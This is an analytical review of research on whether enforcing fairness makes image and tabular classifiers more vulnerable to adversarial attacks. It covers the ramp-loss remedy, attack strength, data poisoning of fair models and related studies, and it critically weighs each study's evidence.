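An overall average can hide opposite changes in different groups. In the worked example with $K=5$, the compact group's average distance to the boundary falls from 1.82 to 0.84 under the fair classifier, while the spread-out group's rises from 3.99 to 4.21, and the spread-out group becomes safer under attack. If the same happened with faces, fair training would protect the groups that an ordinary network serves worst and make the others more vulnerable. The reported boundary errors don't show whether this happened.

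### The groups are the labels

In all of these experiments, the protected group is also the label the network has to predict. Fairness on the ethnicity task means that the network recognises Black faces as accurately as White ones, and on CIFAR-10 that it recognises cats as accurately as trucks. Fioretto and co-authors follow earlier work in this, and Rivas and Frank (2026) note in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* that the practice is common in research on fair adversarial training with images. Rivas and Frank instead use sex as the protected group in a task that predicts income.

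The choice favors the paper's hypothesis because it reproduces the setup of the two-group model. If a network mistakes too many cats for dogs, moving the boundary towards the dogs can correct this, but it leaves more dogs close enough to the boundary for an attack to succeed. The earlier example with two groups of ten inputs showed that equalizing error rates doesn't necessarily have this effect when each group contains several labels, as with men and women who apply for a loan.

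None of the paper's results address this objection. UTKFace would have allowed a suitable test, because its photographs have both age and ethnicity labels. In their problem definition, Tran and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts age, with gender or ethnicity as the protected attribute, but they did not run that experiment.

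## The proposed remedy and what other studies found

To ease the conflict, Tran and colleagues keep the fairness penalty but change the loss that it compares between groups. The usual losses have no upper limit, so a few inputs far on the wrong side of the boundary can dominate a group's average. The authors' replacement, the ramp loss, never exceeds 1:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ramp}}=\min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ 1-Y f_\theta(X))\bigr).$$

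The formula is for two classes, with $Y$ equal to $-1$ or $1$, and $f_\theta(X)$ is the classifier's raw score, whose sign gives the predicted class. $Yf_\theta(X)$ is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong, and its size indicates how far the input is from the boundary. An appendix to *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) compares the ramp loss with the log loss, $\ln(1+e^{-Yf_\theta(X)})$, and the exponential loss, $e^{-Yf_\theta(X)}$. The log loss is the two-class form of cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers.

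| $Yf_\theta(X)$ | Answer | Ramp loss | Log loss | Exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Clearly right | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | Barely right | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| −0.5 | Barely wrong | 1 | 0.97 | 1.65 |
| −3 | Clearly wrong | 1 | 3.05 | 20.09 |

Suppose two groups have ten members each, and the classifier gets nine members of each group right, each with a product of 3. Its one error has a product of −0.5 in group A and −3 in group B. Both groups have an error rate of 10%, but the average log loss is 0.14 in group A and 0.35 in group B, and the average exponential loss is 0.21 in group A and 2.05 in group B. With either of these losses, the fairness penalty favors moving the boundary towards group A to help group B, although the error rates are already equal. The average ramp loss is 0.1 in both groups, so the penalty is zero.

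### What the ceiling changes in the two-group model

The worked example with $K=5$ shows how much this can matter. Here the raw score is the distance $X-\theta$, the two groups must have exactly the same average loss, and the attack size is still 0.1. The thresholds and error rates below follow from the model, but the paper does not report them.

| What is equal across groups | Threshold | Compact group's natural error | Spread-out group's natural error | Robust error, everyone | Right answers that an attack can flip |
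|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −0.67 | 36.9% | 36.9% | 39.2% | 3.6% |
| Ramp loss | −0.33 | 25.1% | 39.5% | 34.3% | 3.0% |
| Log loss | −1.52 | 69.9% | 30.7% | 52.3% | 4.1% |

With the log loss, the spread-out group's distant errors pull the threshold past the compact group's mean. The two groups then have equal losses but very unequal error rates, and the compact group is now worse off. The ramp loss narrows the gap in error rates from 39 points to 14 and lowers the robust error. Tran and colleagues also find that, in the same two-group setting, a fair classifier has a lower robust error when trained with the ramp loss than with either unbounded loss.

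However, the ramp-loss classifier is still easier to fool than the natural one, whose robust error is 26.8%. It beats the classifier with equal error rates only because it leaves part of the gap open. The theorems in the paper already concern error rates, which count a distant error no more heavily than a near one. Capping the loss can therefore undo the extra harm that unbounded losses cause, but it cannot remove the conflict that the authors proved. (The exact thresholds depend on the scale of the scores. If the scores are multiplied by a large number, the ramp loss behaves almost like a count of errors.)

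The ceiling also limits which inputs the network can learn from. The ramp loss is 1 for every wrong answer, so a slight change in the parameters does not alter the loss on an input that the network gets wrong, unless that input lies right at the boundary. The network can learn only from inputs that it gets right by a margin of less than 1. A higher ceiling would let it learn from some near misses too, while still limiting the influence of distant errors. Tran and colleagues give the formula only for two classes and do not explain how they adapted it to image tasks with five to ten classes.

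### Ramp loss and cross-entropy on images

The authors compared networks trained with the two losses in nine combinations of network, attack and task.

| Network | RFGSM attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Ethnicity, age, CIFAR-10 | Ethnicity, age |
| ResNet-50 | Ethnicity, Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST |

Tran and colleagues conclude that networks trained with the ramp loss are both fairer and more robust "in the vast majority of the cases". For VGG-13 on the ethnicity task, they report that the ramp loss lowered the natural and boundary errors of the fair networks. If so, better ordinary accuracy explains only part of the improvement in robustness there.

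The text does not give the size of the improvements or identify the exceptions. It also does not separate two possible benefits. The ramp loss might make any network harder to fool, fair or not, or it might reduce the *additional* vulnerability that comes with a larger fairness penalty. Supporting the second would require comparing how much boundary error rises between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=2$ under each loss. The plots include the $\lambda=0$ networks, but the discussion does not include this comparison.

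### Why the attacks may have been too weak

RFGSM and PGD attacks use the gradient of a loss to decide how to change an input. The ramp loss is flat at zero whenever a classifier is right by a margin of more than 1, so it would give these attacks no direction in which to move such an input.

This is a well-known problem in evaluating defenses. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) recount in *GF-Score* how Athalye and colleagues found in 2018 that many defenses had only obscured the gradients that attacks rely on. Researchers responded with AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

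Tran and colleagues took their attacks from a software package called torchattacks. Its standard versions of RFGSM and PGD use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, whichever loss the network was trained with. This would avoid the most obvious form of the problem, but they do not say whether they kept that setting, and gradient-based attacks can fail for other reasons. They report no gradient-free attacks, and nobody else seems to have tried one on fair networks trained with the ramp loss. The reported gains in robustness are therefore provisional, though the gains in fairness and natural accuracy do not depend on the attack.

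### Altered inputs and corrupted training data

Research on fairness and robustness covers at least three questions. Tran and colleagues ask whether enforcing fairness makes a trained model easier to fool with altered inputs. Other researchers ask whether enforcing fairness makes a model easier to corrupt through its training data, or whether adversarial training makes a model less fair. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

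Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, studied data poisoning, the corruption of training data. They trained logistic regression models, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records, and Adult, a dataset of census records labelled by income. They enforced equalized odds rather than accuracy parity. In the weaker of their two attacks, the attacker can only choose which genuine records to add to the training data.

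Even this attack damaged fair models more than ordinary ones, and stricter fairness made the damage worse. On COMPAS, when the attacker added one record for every five clean ones, the accuracy of the fair models fell almost to that of always predicting the more common label. The most effective attack mostly used records from the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the rarer label. An ordinary model did not have to fit these unusual records and got nearly all of them wrong, but a fair model had to fit some of them to equalise its errors, which reduced its accuracy on everyone else.

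The attack also removed the fairness gains. With one added record for every ten clean ones, a model trained to keep the gap in error rates below 1 percentage point had a gap of 37 points on new data, up from 6 without the attack. An ordinary model had a gap of 21 points without an attack and 26 under the standard poisoning attack. A capped loss would not obviously help here, because the fairness constraint already compares error rates.

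The 2022 preprint's claim to be the first of its kind was too broad, because Chang and colleagues had shown a loss of robustness to poisoned training data two years earlier. Neither version of the vulnerability paper cites them. The claim could hold only for attacks that alter the inputs of a trained model.

### Adversarial training and gaps between classes

Xu and colleagues studied the reverse effect and found that adversarial training makes a network's accuracy more unequal across classes. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) then examined the effect of making this training stronger. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation sizes from 4/255 to 16/255 of the pixel range and tested them all against a one-step attack of size 16/255. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 under attack.

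| Training perturbation | Cats | Deer | Horses | Ships | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Stronger training raised average accuracy by 12 points, but the standard deviation between classes rose from about 11 to 20 points. Some widening is expected when accuracy starts low, because classes cannot differ much if the network misclassifies nearly everything under attack. But this does not explain why accuracy on cats and deer fell. Ma and colleagues also prove that, for a linear classifier and two normally distributed classes, the gap widens as the training perturbation grows.

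Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern across 22 published robust models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Without running any attacks, they scored each class by a guaranteed lower bound on how much an image must be altered to change the model's answer. Cats were the weakest class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models, and more robust models tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. The correlation alone does not show that robustness is *proportionally* less equal in the stronger models, because the gap is an absolute difference and would double if every class's score doubled.

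These results are compatible with the vulnerability paper but do not confirm it. Adversarial training could widen the gaps between classes even if a fairness penalty in ordinary training had no effect on robustness. The two-group model links the two effects because it has only one adjustable threshold. A neural network has millions of parameters and may be able to meet either requirement, fairness or robustness, without giving up the other.

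In *Fairness is essential for robustness*, Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025) seek a particular kind of fairness, which is more equal robustness across classes within adversarial training. Despite its title, the paper therefore does not directly contradict Tran and colleagues.

### Attacks that target fairness

An attacker may also want to make a model unfair rather than inaccurate. Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, argue that defending a model against one of these attacks helps defend it against the other. In an earlier preprint of the work, *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, Chai and Wang (2023) give an example from a collection of celebrity photographs, where a small perturbation increased the difference in true positive rates between younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86.

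In a loan model, for example, the two attacks agree on only some applicants. An attacker who wants to widen the gap in approvals raises the scores of the advantaged group and lowers those of the disadvantaged group. An attacker who wants to cause errors raises the scores of people who would default and lowers those of people who would repay. Both therefore want the bank to approve advantaged applicants who would default and refuse disadvantaged applicants who would repay. They push the scores of the remaining applicants in opposite directions.

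For the remaining cases, Chai and Wang rely on similarities between the groups. They compare an advantaged applicant whom the bank rightly approves with a similar applicant from the disadvantaged group. An attack on accuracy can change the first applicant's score by no more than an attack on fairness can change the second's, plus a term that grows with the distance between the two applicants. The proof assumes that the slope of the model's score changes gradually. If the groups have little in common or there are many features, the added term can be so large that the bound is of little use.

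In the published paper, Chai and colleagues report that their training method improved robustness to both kinds of attack. This does not contradict Tran and colleagues, because robustness of fairness is different from fairness itself. A model that approves 70% of one group and 40% of another is unfair, but its fairness is perfectly robust if no attack can change those rates. Chai and colleagues' method also combines a fairness constraint with adversarial training, so we can't tell from its improvement over ordinary training what the constraint would do alone. They warn that enforcing fairness during training does not necessarily protect a model against attacks on its fairness.

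### A parity limit within adversarial training

Rivas and Frank come closer to testing the effect of a fairness constraint. They used 45,222 records from the Adult data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex was the protected attribute and was not an input. They adversarially trained a logistic regression model and a small neural network, with and without a form of demographic parity that limits the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. The attack could change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

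In the table below, balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. The parity gap is the difference between the share of men and the share of women that the model predicts are high earners.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy, attack | Parity gap, attack | Right answers that the attack flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
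| Logistic, adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 19.2 points | 2.37% |
| Logistic, adversarial with parity limit | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.2 points | 1.94% |
| Network, adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 3.30% |
| Network, adversarial with parity limit | 74.3% | 71.1% | 9.6 points | 3.03% |

Under attack, the limit roughly halved the parity gap and lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 and 3.1 points. Without an attack, it lowered balanced accuracy slightly more, by 4.9 and 3.2 points. The attack also flipped a slightly smaller share of the correct answers with the limit in place. The fairer models were therefore less accurate but no more vulnerable to the attack. This fits the earlier observation that a model can satisfy demographic parity by responding less to its input.

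The limit did not make the models fairer by every measure. Under attack, the share of high earners that the network without the limit correctly identified was 10 points higher for men than for women. With the limit, it was 10 points higher for women.

The evidence is narrow. Rivas and Frank used one dataset and three random seeds, and the small drop in how many of the network's answers flipped is well within the variation between seeds. The attack they used for testing took ten steps from one random starting point, so a stronger one might have flipped more answers. The training attack's ten steps were so small that it could move each field by only 0.1 standard deviations.

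They also did not train a fair model without adversarial training, so they did not make the comparison that Tran and colleagues' claim depends on. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Tran and colleagues' experiments.

### Which groups become more vulnerable

Jesse Cresswell's 2025 review, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, collects cases in which improving one desirable property of a model harms another. Cresswell writes that fairness interventions can make underrepresented groups more susceptible to attack by giving them more influence on a model, and cites Chang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues for this, not the vulnerability paper.

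Neither study is good evidence for the statement. Chang and colleagues found that attackers exploit the extra influence of a small group, but the attack hurt the majority more when the model was fair and the minority more when it was unconstrained. Their attack also corrupts the training data, whereas the statement appears in the review's discussion of altered inputs. Xu and colleagues' central finding is about how adversarial training affects fairness, rather than how fairness affects adversarial vulnerability.

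The two-group model also suggests the opposite, because in it the better-served group becomes more vulnerable. But that model assumes groups of equal size. In a real network, a small group could still become more vulnerable, for example if the network memorised the group's few training images instead of learning features that hold up under attack.
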